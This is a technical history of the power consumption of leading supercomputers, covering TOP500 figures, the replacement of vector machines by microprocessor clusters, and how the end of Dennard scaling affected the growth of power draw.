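| 2012 | Sequoia | 16.3 petaflops | 7.9 | List |
| 2012 | Titan | 17.6 petaflops | 8.2 | List |
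| 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 petaflops | 17.8 | List; 24 with cooling |
| 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93.0 petaflops | 15.4 | List |
| 2019 | Summit | 149 petaflops | 10.1 | List; 13 with cooling |
| 2020 | Fugaku | 442 petaflops | 29.9 | List |
| 2023 | Frontier | 1,194 petaflops | 22.7 | List |
| 2025 | El Capitan | 1,809 petaflops | 29.7 | List |
| 2026 | LineShine | 2,198 petaflops | 42.2 | List |

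The larger figures for Tianhe-2 and Summit come from Pilz and colleagues. These figures are about a third higher than the list's because they include cooling and power conversion, so both sets can be right.

### What the early power figures count

The TOP500 list had no power figures until June 2008. Under the original rules, set out in TOP500's *Highlights* (2008), owners had to measure power while the machine ran Linpack and leave out backup power supplies, non-essential disks and the water-cooling jackets around air-cooled racks. The compilers refused "name-plate" ratings, the maximum power printed on the equipment, because these can be several times what a machine uses. Figures for earlier record-holders followed no such rules, and those for one machine differ by a factor of almost four.

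That machine is the Earth Simulator, which Japan built in Yokohama to model the climate, the oceans and the solid Earth. A chart by Wu-chun Feng and Kirk Cameron, who started the Green500 ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers, puts its power draw at 12 megawatts. *Green Supercomputing Comes of Age* (Feng, Feng and Ge, 2008) repeats the figure and puts the machine's annual power and cooling bill at $10 million. But TOP500 lists the machine at 3.2 megawatts. TOP500's compilers must have added that number later, since it appears on every list back to June 2002.

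Cooling cannot account for the whole difference. By the rule of thumb in Feng and colleagues' article, each megawatt of computing needed another 0.7 megawatts of cooling, which would bring 3.2 megawatts to only 5.4. The 12 megawatts more likely come from an electrical rating, which is a limit and not a measurement of the power drawn. Lecture slides in Imperial College London's *Advanced Computer Architecture Chapter 7.6* (2003) give 20 kilovolt-amperes for each of the machine's 640 nodes, or groups of eight processors, for a total of 12,800. Each cabinet held two nodes, so the total would be half as large if the rating actually applied to a cabinet.

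The power ratings of the machine's parts suggest a total near TOP500's figure. Watanabe and Otsuka list 140 watts for a processor and 60 watts for a memory unit in *The Whole Earth Simulator*. The 5,120 processors would have drawn 0.7 megawatts, and the memory units, 32 to a node, another 1.2. That leaves 1.3 megawatts of the listed 3.2 for the network, disks, fans and losses in the power supplies, which is plausible, whereas it is hard to see how those items could have used 10 megawatts.

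The operator's records also rule out 12 megawatts, although their units are ambiguous. *System Operation of the Earth Simulator (ES2)* (Itakura, 2010) lists about 4,000 "KWH" for each month of 2008 in which the full system ran. A machine this size uses that much in about an hour, so the entries can't be monthly totals in kilowatt-hours. The site drew about 4 megawatts if they are hourly averages, or about 5.5 if they are monthly totals in thousands of kilowatt-hours. The higher figure is almost exactly 3.2 megawatts plus cooling, by the rule of thumb.

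If the Earth Simulator had drawn 12 megawatts, no later leader would have drawn more until the K computer in November 2011, and power would have grown by about 5 percent a year from the Earth Simulator to LineShine. With the 3.2-megawatt figure, power grew by 11 percent a year over the same period, and Jaguar set a new power record in 2009.

The power figures for ASCI White, a nuclear-weapons computer at Livermore, have a similar problem. Feng and Cameron's chart gives 6 megawatts, while Feng and colleagues give 2. The usual breakdown is 3 megawatts for the computer and 3 for cooling, which explains the higher figure but not the lower one. The computer's own draw is therefore uncertain, between 2 and 3 megawatts.

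With these corrections, ASCI White in 2000 was the first leading scientific machine to match the 3 megawatts of a whole SAGE site. Even the lowest estimate for the computer comes to 3.4 megawatts with cooling added. Without cooling, the first leader above 3 megawatts was the Earth Simulator in 2002. The leaders after it drew less than that until Jaguar in November 2009.

### Growth over fifty years and over shorter periods

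The power drawn by the fastest machine rose 367-fold in fifty years, an average of 12.5 percent a year, doubling about every six years. Over the same period, theoretical peak speed rose 17-billion-fold and efficiency about 47-million-fold.

The growth rate depends on the starting point here too. Measured from ENIAC, it is only 7 percent a year, because power draw barely rose in the first forty years. It was 6 percent a year between the Cray-1 and the Cray-2, then 18 percent between the Cray-2 and the Earth Simulator, as manufacturers learned to join thousands of processors into one machine.

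The next table splits each period's yearly growth factor for speed into the factors for efficiency and power. A factor of 0.90 means a fall of 10 percent a year. The rows that start with the Cray-1 use theoretical peak speeds.

| Period | Machines | Speed | Efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–2002 | Cray-1 to Earth Simulator | 1.61 | 1.42 | 1.14 |
| 2002–2008 | Earth Simulator to Roadrunner | 1.75 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
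| 2008–2013 | Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 | 2.01 | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| 2013–2019 | Tianhe-2 to Summit | 1.28 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 2019–2026 | Summit to LineShine | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 1976–2026 | Cray-1 to LineShine | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.13 |

Power fell in the two periods when efficiency grew faster than speed. These periods begin and end at high and low points, which exaggerates the swings. A line fitted to the logarithms of the power figures for all thirteen leaders from Roadrunner to LineShine rises by 12 percent a year, close to the fifty-year average, and a typical machine lies within a factor of 1.6 of that line. Joining the first and last points gives 17 percent a year, because Roadrunner drew unusually little power for its date.

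Averages across the top ten provide a check that does not depend on a single machine. The average top-ten system drew 1.32 megawatts in June 2008, according to TOP500, and the nine top-ten systems with power figures in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) average 22.8 megawatts. That is growth of 17 percent a year. Starting instead from the 2.45 megawatts in TOP500's *Highlights* (2009) lowers the rate to 14 percent. A defensible estimate for the years since 2008 is therefore anywhere from 12 to 17 percent a year.

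### Is 1.45 times a year the right figure for speed?

Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) gave a lower estimate of the growth in speed. In *Green HPC*, they analyzed the TOP500 lists and found that Linpack performance doubled every 1.87 years on average, which is growth by a factor of 1.45 a year. Pilz and colleagues cited this as the growth rate of the list's fastest machine from 1994 to 2023 and compared it with the factor of 2.5 a year they had found for AI supercomputers.

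A growth rate of 1.45 times a year is much too low for the fastest machine over that whole period. The leader of 1993 ran at 59.7 gigaflops, according to Feng and colleagues, and Frontier reached 1,194 petaflops in 2023. That is a 20-million-fold increase in thirty years, or 1.75 times a year. At 1.45 times a year, the increase would have been less than 70,000-fold. Figures in another table in *Green HPC* also imply faster growth for the top machine, at 1.66 times a year between 2010 and 2022. Benhari and colleagues plotted the leader and the average of the list together and did not specify which one the doubling time describes. AI supercomputers still grew faster than the traditional leaders, but by a smaller margin than the comparison suggests.

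The 1.45 does fit the later part of the record. Benhari and colleagues noted a clear slowdown in 2013, and between Tianhe-2 in that year and Frontier in 2023, the leader's speed grew by a factor of 1.43 a year. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.39 a year and power by only 1.025, so nearly all of the extra speed came from better hardware. Over the longer period from Roadrunner to Frontier, the yearly growth factors were 1.60 for speed, 1.38 for efficiency and 1.16 for power.

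By contrast, LineShine's speed advantage over Frontier comes entirely from using more electricity. It is 84 percent faster than Frontier was in 2023 and draws 86 percent more power. It is also less efficient than its predecessor, El Capitan, at 52 gigaflops per watt compared with 61. LineShine is only one design, and it has no accelerators, but efficiency has also improved more slowly among the most efficient machines. The best result on the Green500 rose from 4.5 gigaflops per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 in 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) found no significant improvement on the most recent lists it covered. KAIROS, the leader in June 2026, reached 73.3, a gain of just 12 percent in almost three years.

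The two papers also give the average electricity use of groups of leading machines. It was nearly constant from 2014 to 2018 and, according to the earlier paper, doubled by 2022. The flat years and the later rise therefore extended well beyond the fastest machine.

### When a new leader drew less power

The power drawn by the fastest machine has sometimes fallen, though journalists have often described it as climbing steadily. Tom's Hardware's *The Top 5 Supercomputers More Power Hungry Than Ever* reported, when the K computer led with 12.7 megawatts, that overall power consumption was "expanding at a rapid pace". Seven months later Sequoia took first place. It was about one and a half times as fast as the K computer and drew 7.9 megawatts, 38 percent less. EnterpriseTech's *Wu Feng Analyzes Green500 Data to Find a Path to Exascale Computing* (2013) still described the power used by successive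 generations of computers as going up.

First place has changed hands fourteen times since the Earth Simulator held it. By the figures in the first table, power rose clearly in six of those changes, fell in six, and stayed about level in two (Roadrunner and Titan). It fell with BlueGene/L, Tianhe-1A, Sequoia, TaihuLight, Summit and Frontier, by amounts ranging from 14 percent for TaihuLight to 42 percent for Tianhe-1A. TaihuLight's drop is too small to be certain, given the errors the measurement rules allowed, but the others are at least 24 percent.

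The drop in power with BlueGene/L was at first much larger than the table shows. IBM built the machine from low-power processors designed for embedded devices, and each rack drew 28 kilowatts, according to Feng and colleagues. When it took the lead in November 2004, it had only 16 racks, which would have drawn about 0.45 megawatts in total. It was twice as fast as the Earth Simulator and used a seventh of the power. Livermore could have kept that small machine and its low electricity bill, but it used the efficient design to build a much larger one. By November 2007 BlueGene/L had 104 racks and drew 2.3 megawatts, still less than the Earth Simulator.

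Power draw grew overall because the rises were larger than the falls. Jaguar, the K computer and Fugaku each drew about three times as much power as the leader before them, and Tianhe-2 drew more than twice as much. No fall in power draw after BlueGene/L's debut came close to halving it.

The power drawn by the fastest machine stayed near 100 or 200 kilowatts until the 1980s and has since grown about 200-fold, with frequent and sometimes large falls. The common summary that each new leader needs more power than the last is therefore wrong. Efficiency improved far more than power increased, but power still grew because buyers wanted speed to grow faster than efficiency.

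Tracking only the fastest machine also leaves out some of the largest power users. Fugaku still drew 29.9 megawatts after Frontier, which drew less, overtook it. TOP500's June 2026 table lists Aurora, the fourth-fastest machine, at 38.7 megawatts, more than El Capitan or Frontier. The highest power draw on the list has risen much more steadily than the fastest machine's draw.

All six falls in power happened when first place passed to a different institution with a machine of a different design, so a fall does not mean that anyone had decided to use less electricity. At Oak Ridge, the only laboratory to have had four of these leaders, power rose every time, from 7.0 megawatts for Jaguar to 8.2 for Titan, 10.1 for Summit and 22.7 for Frontier. Japan's three leaders drew 3.2, then 12.7, then 29.9 megawatts. At Livermore, power rose from 2.3 megawatts for the completed BlueGene/L to 7.9 for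 Sequoia and 29.7 for El Capitan.

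## Ordinary microprocessors replace custom vector processors

The power drawn by the fastest computer began its long rise as supercomputers changed from a few custom processors to thousands of mass-market ones. The older design had a practical size limit, while the newer one can grow as long as the buyer can pay for it, power it and program it.

### How a vector processor works

Scientific programs spend much of their time doing the same operation on long rows of numbers, such as the temperatures at every point of a weather map. An ordinary, or scalar, processor handles a row one number at a time. To add two rows, it loads a number from each, adds them, stores the result, checks whether it has reached the end and, if not, starts again. A vector processor needs only a few instructions to add the two rows: one to load each row, one to add them and one to store the result.

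Much of the speed comes from a pipeline. Adding two floating-point numbers takes several steps, including lining up their points, adding the digits and rounding. A pipelined adder has separate circuits for each step, so a new pair of numbers can enter at every clock tick while earlier pairs move through the later steps. If one addition takes s steps, n additions take s + n − 1 ticks in a pipeline, compared with s × n if each has to finish before the next begins. With 6 steps and 64 additions, that is 69 ticks instead of 384.

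The Cray-1 held its rows of numbers in registers, which are small, very fast stores inside the processor. It was more than ten times as fast as the scalar computers of its day, according to *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999). Control Data's rival machine, the Cyber 205, took rows straight from main memory. Its operations were slow to start, so it reached full speed only on long rows.

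Vector hardware does nothing for the parts of a program that don't work on rows. If a fraction f of the running time can go v times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole program:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/v)

When 80 percent of a program runs ten times as fast, the whole program runs only 3.6 times as fast. This limited the Cray-1 less than its rivals because the Cray-1 was also the fastest scalar computer of its time.

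### Bipolar and CMOS circuits

Cray Research built its large vector machines of the late 1980s and early 1990s from emitter-coupled logic (ECL). ECL uses bipolar transistors, the current-controlled type common in early transistor computers. A steady current always flows through one of two branches of an ECL circuit, and switching moves it to the other. The transistors switch quickly because they never turn fully on, but the constant current draws power even when the circuit is idle. The most powerful Crays needed liquid cooling to prevent what the Los Angeles Times (1991) called a "meltdown".

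Mass-market microprocessors used complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) circuits, which pair transistors of opposite types. When one transistor in a pair is on, the other is off and blocks the path between the power supply and ground, so the circuit draws much current only while switching. Manufacturers could therefore pack CMOS circuits densely without overheating them. By the early 1990s, ECL was only "somewhat" faster than CMOS and much more expensive, according to Strohmaier and colleagues.

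ECL and CMOS circuits are both microchips, so the move to CMOS changed the type of transistor but not the substrate. It was also separate from the move away from vector processors, since Fujitsu and NEC switched to CMOS in the mid-1990s and kept making vector machines. Cray's last ECL model, the T-90 of 1995, sold poorly because it offered too little speed for its price.

### The case for the "killer micros"

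Eugene Brooks of Livermore coined the phrase "attack of the killer micros" for the threat that microprocessors posed to supercomputers. He gave a talk under that title and argued the case in an October 1989 online discussion, *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (McCalpin, 1989). He reported that Intel's i860 microprocessor had beaten a Cray X-MP on a mostly scalar program, even though the i860's compiler was still immature. He expected microprocessors to win at vector work too within a few years. He predicted that supercomputers would then consist of hundreds or thousands of mass-market processors, with the network between them almost the only custom part. Brooks did not expect these machines to run cool, because they would pack so many heat sources together.

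Eric Raymond, a programmer, argued in the same discussion that "speed goes where the volume market is". Designing a fast processor costs about the same whether the manufacturer sells a hundred or a million. The world had only 530 vector supercomputers in 1992, by a count that Strohmaier and colleagues reproduce. If a processor costs $50 million to design, that adds $100,000 to the price of each computer when spread over 500 supercomputers, but only $10 when spread over 5 million desktop computers. A company with the larger market can also afford to release new designs more often.

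Two other participants explained why customers would switch. George Seibel, of the University of California, San Francisco, observed that most scientists shared a supercomputer with many others, so calculations per dollar mattered more to them than the speed of one processor. Bill Davidsen expected vector machines to remain useful but expensive, because fewer customers would share the cost of vector designs as microprocessors took over the other work.

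### The vector camp's reply

John McCalpin, then at Florida State University, answered that beating a Cray at scalar work was irrelevant. His programs ran more than 100 times as fast on an ETA-10G vector supercomputer as on a workstation with a leading microprocessor. They needed hundreds of hours on the supercomputer and would have taken more than a year on the workstation.

His main objection was about memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. At every clock tick, a vector pipeline takes in two 64-bit numbers and puts out one, 24 bytes in all. Supercomputers kept up by interleaving their memory, placing neighboring numbers in separate banks so that one bank could deliver while another recovered. Ordinary programs don't need so much bandwidth, so McCalpin saw a strong financial reason for chipmakers to leave it out. Robert Colwell, of the computer maker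 Multiflow, argued that supercomputers were expensive because of their memory systems. He said microprocessor companies would have to spend the same money or persuade scientists to do without the performance.

McCalpin also doubted that chips designed to work alone or in groups of two to four would work well in groups of thousands. Supercomputer buyers were too small a market to change what chipmakers produced, and software for machines with thousands of chips was immature.

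Brooks replied that memory manufacturers would soon build interleaving into their chips. They later did, but memory still limits many scientific programs. Brooks was right about what customers would buy, but El Capitan runs HPCG, the benchmark that stresses memory, at less than 1 percent of its Linpack speed, which suggests that McCalpin was right about bandwidth.

### Massively parallel machines, Beowulf and ASCI Red

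In the vector machines of the 1980s, all processors shared one memory. Each processor needed a fast path to every part of it, and those paths became harder to build as the number of processors grew. Even the T-90 had at most 32 processors. A massively parallel machine avoids this problem by giving each processor its own memory and connecting the processors through a network.

A massively parallel machine, the Thinking Machines CM-5, led the first TOP500 list in June 1993. It had 1,024 processors and a Linpack speed of 59.7 gigaflops, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Each of its Sun microprocessors had four vector coprocessors to help with arithmetic, so the CM-5 did not rely on ordinary microprocessors alone. The next leader, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, was a massively parallel machine built from vector processors.

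The economics that hurt Cray also hurt the companies that specialized in massively parallel machines. Thinking Machines stopped making hardware in 1994. Strohmaier and colleagues count 14 major supercomputer companies in the early 1990s, of which only IBM and three Japanese firms survived the decade on their own. Makers of workstations and business servers took much of the market because their other customers had already paid for the designs.

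In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, connected 16 ordinary personal-computer processors with standard Ethernet and ran the free operating system Linux on them. They named the machine Beowulf, and the name came to mean any cluster of this kind. University departments could now build a parallel computer from parts ordered from a catalog.

ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, connected thousands of Intel Pentium Pro processors, a type also sold in office computers, through a custom network. It was the first machine to exceed a teraflop, or 10^12 operations per second, on Linpack. The Department of Energy dates the milestone to 1996, before the full machine was delivered. ASCI Red ranked first on the TOP500 in June 1997, and by 1999 it had 9,632 processors and ran at 2.4 teraflops. It drew about seven times as much power as a Cray-1.

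### How the TOP500 changed

The table shows the change across the lists that have published counts. The vector share for 1993 is an inference. Cray had 40 percent of all the machines on that list and 60 percent of the vector machines, so about two-thirds of the list must have been vector machines.

| List | All 500 machines | The ten fastest |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | About 67% vector, 31% massively parallel | CM-5s in the first four places |
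| June 1996 | – | Last appearance of a shared-memory vector machine |
| November 1998 | – | All ten built from microprocessors |
| November 1999 | 7 clusters (1%) | – |
| November 2002 | 93 clusters (19%) | Vector machine first; two PC clusters |
| November 2004 | 294 clusters (59%) | BlueGene/L first |

Microprocessors therefore took over the top ten in about five years, and clusters spread through the rest of the list in another five. Clusters spread quickly because they offered roughly ten times the performance per dollar, according to *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005). The number of listed machines with Intel processors rose from 6 in November 2000 to 318 four years later. By June 2001, every vector machine on the list came from Japan (TOP500, 2001).

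### The Earth Simulator

Japan's Earth Simulator, built from NEC vector processors, took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2002. It accounted for 16 percent of the combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines, according to TOP500 (2003). TOP500 (2002) gives figures for comparing it with its closest rivals that November.

| Machine | Processors | Linpack, teraflops | Share of theoretical peak |
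|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator (vector) | 5,120 | 35.9 | 88% |
| ASCI Q, one of two segments (microprocessors) | 4,096 | 7.7 | 75% |
| ASCI White (microprocessors) | 8,192 | 7.2 | 59% |
| MCR (PC cluster) | 2,304 | 5.7 | 51% |

Linpack makes few demands on memory, so it probably understates the advantage of vector machines. A real program is a better test. In 2002 a simulation of the global atmosphere ran at 26.6 teraflops on the Earth Simulator, or 65 percent of its peak, and won that year's Gordon Bell Prize for outstanding performance on scientific programs. The 1999 winner, a simulation of turbulence on a microprocessor machine called ASCI Blue Pacific, reached 1.18 teraflops, about 31 percent of peak. The problems were different, and both teams had tuned their programs unusually well, so the twofold difference in share of peak is only a rough guide.

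The longer record gives less support to the case for vector processors. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) compared the speed of each year's prizewinning program with the Linpack speed of the fastest machine. The ratio averaged about 50 percent between 1993 and 2014 and fell only slightly. If microprocessors had been very poor at running real scientific programs, the ratio should have dropped sharply as they took over. However, prizewinning programs tend to suit the available machines, and the ratio leaves out programs that ran badly.

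The Earth Simulator was also efficient. At 3.2 megawatts, it delivered 11 gigaflops per kilowatt, compared with 2.4 to 3.6 for ASCI White, which was two years older. Custom vector processors could therefore be efficient once they used CMOS, but their weakness was the lack of a mass market. The project cost about $500 million, including the building and NEC's development of the processors. American laboratories mostly bought technology that business customers had already paid to develop. The Earth Simulator started a vigorous debate in the United States about this policy, but the only American vector machine still in production, the Cray X1, accounted for just 10 systems on a 2003 TOP500 list.

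The Earth Simulator was the last traditional vector machine to lead the list, but vector processing continued in other kinds of chips. Paralogos' *The Dead Supercomputer Society* recounts how microprocessor designers borrowed from the supercomputers their chips were displacing, adopting pipelines and instructions that act on several numbers at once. Graphics processors later used similar methods on a larger scale.

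### When size becomes a number of nodes

A cluster consists of many nearly identical nodes, each with its own processors and memory. Apart from the network and storage, its power draw is simple to calculate:

power = number of nodes × power per node

A buyer with twice the money can order about twice as many nodes. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the average number of processor chips in new TOP500 machines, excluding vector machines and those with accelerators, grew 29 percent a year until 2008, which compounds to a 21-fold increase over twelve years. If each chip's power draw had stayed constant, the power draw of these machines would have grown at the same rate. After 2008 the number of chips grew by only 7 percent a year.

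Programming also limits how many nodes are useful. By Amdahl's law, a program that can divide 99 percent of its work among 1,000 processors runs only 91 times as fast as on one. At 99.9 percent, it runs 500 times as fast. Scientists can often get around this limit by giving a larger machine a larger problem, in which the divisible part is a larger share of the work. A prizewinning run on ASCI Red, for example, simulated 322 million particles attracting one another by gravity. Running larger problems this way gives scientists another reason to want large machines.

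### Green Destiny

If a supercomputer's size depends on its number of nodes, more efficient nodes could lead to smaller machines or to ones with more nodes. Two designs from the early 2000s used low-power processors but were at opposite extremes of size.

Wu-chun Feng's team at Los Alamos built Green Destiny in 2002 from 240 Transmeta Crusoe processors, low-power chips that did part of their work in software. The cluster covered 5 square feet and drew as little as 3.2 kilowatts without disks. Feng and colleagues report that it ran for two years in a dusty warehouse at 85 degrees Fahrenheit, with no cooling and no unplanned stops. The team raised its speed by 50 to 100 percent by improving the chips' software, and the machine eventually reached 101 gigaflops on Linpack.

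Nine years earlier, that speed would have made Green Destiny the fastest computer in the world, well ahead of the CM-5. In 2002 it was too slow for the TOP500, which required 134 gigaflops in June and 196 in November. Many supercomputer specialists ridiculed the machine for giving up too much speed.

Matching the Earth Simulator would have taken about 355 copies of Green Destiny, even if they had worked together perfectly. They would have had about 85,000 processors and drawn about 1.8 megawatts, at 5 kilowatts per copy. Feng and colleagues use the 5-kilowatt figure in a comparison with ASCI White, perhaps because it includes disks.

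### BlueGene/L

IBM designed BlueGene/L for Livermore on the same principle but at a very different scale. Its embedded processors were slower than the best ones for personal computers, but they saved space and power. IBM saved more of both by giving each node little memory, and it connected the nodes through several specialized networks. The machine needed an enormous number of processors to be fast, and many experts doubted that scientists could use them all.

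The 16-rack version that overtook the Earth Simulator was only a quarter of the machine IBM and Livermore had already planned, as Strohmaier and colleagues reported. They eventually built 104 racks, with 212,992 processors, rather than the roughly 64 racks in the original plan.

The completed machine delivered about 208 gigaflops per kilowatt, more than 18 times as many as the Earth Simulator. At that efficiency, matching the Earth Simulator's speed would have taken about 0.17 megawatts instead of 3.2. Livermore used most of the gain for speed instead. Its machine ran 13 times as fast as the Earth Simulator and drew 2.3 megawatts, 28 percent less.

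Livermore's choice fits how American officials described demand at the time. Ed Oliver, who headed the Department of Energy's office for scientific computing, told a symposium that its researchers were "truly insatiable for cycles", meaning computing time, according to Berkeley Lab. His office paid for supercomputers, so he had a reason to stress the need for them. Even so, Livermore wanted more computing than 16 efficient racks could supply, and it could buy more racks of the same kind. Green Destiny stayed small because its builders had set out to show how little space and power a useful cluster needed.

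## Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

From the 1970s to the mid-2000s, chipmakers could expect a smaller transistor to draw less power, roughly in proportion to its area. A new chip could hold twice as many transistors as the old one, run them faster and, in principle, give off no more heat. Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It broke down as the largest supercomputers were coming to use many thousands of microprocessors.

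### Deriving the rule

The transistors in a CMOS chip each have an electrode called the gate, and a thin layer of insulation separates it from the silicon underneath. When the voltage on the gate passes a certain threshold, current can flow through the silicon. The gate and the wires leading to it store electric charge, so they act as a capacitor. Filling a capacitance C from a supply at voltage V takes a charge of CV and an energy of CV², all of which has become heat by the time the capacitor empties again. If the circuit does this f times a second, its power is

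P = C V² f

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) proposed dividing every dimension of the transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor, k. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, so the smaller device behaves like the larger one.

Capacitance is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulation. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. The V² term falls by k². The time a circuit takes to switch is proportional to VC/I, where I is the current, and all three quantities fall by k. Switching time therefore also falls by k, and f can rise by k. Putting these together gives

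power per transistor = (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space, and power per unit area does not change. Dennard and colleagues tested the idea by making two sets of transistors, one with dimensions one-fifth those of the other. After they adjusted the scales by a factor of five, the current measurements nearly matched.

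A typical generation of chips had k = 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The table shows the changes over one generation, first by Dennard's rule and then with the voltage held fixed. Each entry is the new value divided by the old one.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
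| Capacitance, C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared, V² | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency, f | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| Switching operations per joule | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If voltage stays fixed and clock speeds keep rising, a chip of the same size draws almost twice as much power with each generation. Efficiency still improves, because a smaller capacitor takes less energy to charge, but by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.7.

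### How closely the industry followed it

Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recount in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that chipmakers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing equipment. The switch to CMOS had saved enough power to make this possible. Voltage then fell in step with transistor size until the generation with 130-nanometer features.

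Power per unit area still rose about 30-fold over these two decades, mainly because designers doubled the clock speed in each generation. Faster transistors alone would have allowed an increase of only 1.4 times. Designers got the rest by improving circuits and cutting pipelines into shorter steps, which used a lot of energy. The National Research Council cites an estimate that if Intel had made its 486 and Pentium 4 processors with the same transistors, the Pentium 4 would have been about 6 times as fast but would have drawn 23 times as much power.

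By the early 2000s, the hottest processors were approaching 130 watts, about the most that air cooling could remove from a chip. Chips hit the "power wall" both because the voltage stopped falling and because, by then, designers had no room left to make them hotter.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through. Its threshold voltage works like a barrier that electrons have to climb, and heat gives a few of them enough energy to get over it. The number that do depends exponentially on the height of the barrier. At ordinary temperatures, leakage current rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold:

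leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage / 100 mV)

Dennard's rule requires the threshold to fall along with the supply voltage. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, which made leakage negligible. *Leakage Current* (Kim, Austin and colleagues, 2003) gives a typical threshold of 350 millivolts by the 130-nanometer generation. By the formula, that 450-millivolt drop increased the leakage of each transistor about 30,000-fold. One more generation with k = 1.4 would have lowered the threshold by another 100 millivolts and increased leakage another tenfold.

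Total power is the sum of switching power and leakage power, which is the supply voltage times the leakage current. Leakage power became a significant part of the total at about the 90-nanometer generation, so designers largely stopped lowering the threshold voltage. They couldn't keep lowering the supply voltage alone, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between the two voltages. With the threshold voltages of 2003, halving the supply voltage would have cut the maximum clock speed by about 70 percent.

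Some leakage is worth accepting. Raising the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts cuts leakage by about 90 percent, but it makes switching about 15 percent slower, and recovering that speed takes a higher supply voltage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the best compromise is to have leakage power at about 30 percent of switching power.

Dennard and colleagues warned in 1974 that leakage below the threshold voltage would not shrink along with transistors, because it depends on temperature. Cooling the chip far below room temperature would reduce the leakage, but in most settings the refrigeration would use more power than it saved.

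Changing a transistor's material does not remove the limit if it still switches by raising and lowering an energy barrier. The National Research Council included carbon nanotube and graphene transistors in this group, and cited a study of other exotic materials that found at most about a twofold improvement at the same power. Escaping the limit would require a different kind of switch, such as one based on quantum tunneling, tiny mechanical relays or the spin of electrons. In 2011 the Council expected any such device to be at least a decade from mass production.

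### Flat clocks, more cores and idle silicon

Chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but running them all faster would have used too much power. They stopped raising clock speeds and instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. In *Power, Cooling, and Energy Consumption for the Petascale and Beyond*, Shalf, Tschudi and colleagues described the number of cores as doubling every 18 months, as clock speeds once had.

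Two slow cores can do the work of one fast core on less power. Under Kim and colleagues' approximation, a core running at half speed needs only 65 percent of its full-speed voltage. Two such cores draw 2 × 0.5 × 0.65², or 42 percent, of the switching power of one full-speed core. But they take up twice the area, leak more current, and help only if the program can divide its work between them.

Adding more cores doesn't solve the heat problem. If voltage is fixed and the chip's total power can't rise while the clock speeds up by a factor of 1.4, only about half of the transistors in a new generation can switch at their full rate. If the clock speed stays the same, about 70 percent can. Engineers call the part that has to stay idle or run slowly "dark silicon". This unused capacity gives designers a reason to add specialized circuits that do one job efficiently and stay off the rest of the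 time.

The 130-watt ceiling applied to air cooling, and later chips exceeded it. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, list 500-watt chips among the developments that a 2008 study for DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, did not foresee. Water cooling lets Frontier's designers put up to 400 kilowatts in one cabinet, but the owner has to build a cooling plant to remove the heat.

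### What changed for the largest machines

A supercomputer's power can be written as

power = number of arithmetic units × operations per second in each unit × energy per operation

Under Dennard scaling, a laboratory could replace its processors with the same number of new ones and get about 2.7 times the performance from the same electricity. Once clock speeds stopped rising, more performance required more arithmetic units working at the same time. Doubling the number of units raises power by about 40 percent if smaller transistors cut the energy per operation by a factor of 1.4. The only way to avoid that increase is to use a design that wastes less energy.

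Kogge and Dally's comparison of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, with Frontier shows this pattern. Processor clock speeds barely changed. Total processor cycles per second across the machine rose about 14-fold, while Linpack speed rose about 1,000-fold. The remaining factor of roughly 75 came from more arithmetic in each cycle, mostly in graphics chips.

Design already affected power draw before then. In 2007, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated how much power a 10-petaflop computer for climate modeling would need. It would draw 179 megawatts with ordinary AMD Opteron processors and 27 megawatts with the embedded processors of BlueGene/L, HPCwire (2008) reported. The laboratory's slides give 20 megawatts for the BlueGene/L version. A version with processors customized for climate models would have needed 2.5 megawatts, according to the National Research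 Council. All three designs use silicon chips and existed only on paper, but the highest estimate is about 70 times the lowest.

### The projections of 2007

Berkeley Lab's supercomputing specialists were among those who warned that Dennard scaling had ended. Slides by Shalf, Tschudi and colleagues included the line "Dennard scaling is dead!" and reproduced Oak Ridge's forecast of its own power needs. Oak Ridge expected a petaflop machine to require another 10 megawatts by 2008 and its planned systems to require 40 to 50 megawatts in total by 2011, with cooling adding 75 percent. The first two petaflop leaders, Roadrunner and Oak Ridge's Jaguar, drew 2.3 and 7.0 megawatts. The forecast for 2011 was much too high. Jaguar's successor, Titan, drew 8.2 megawatts in 2012, and even Frontier draws only about half of what Oak Ridge had expected to need for all its systems.

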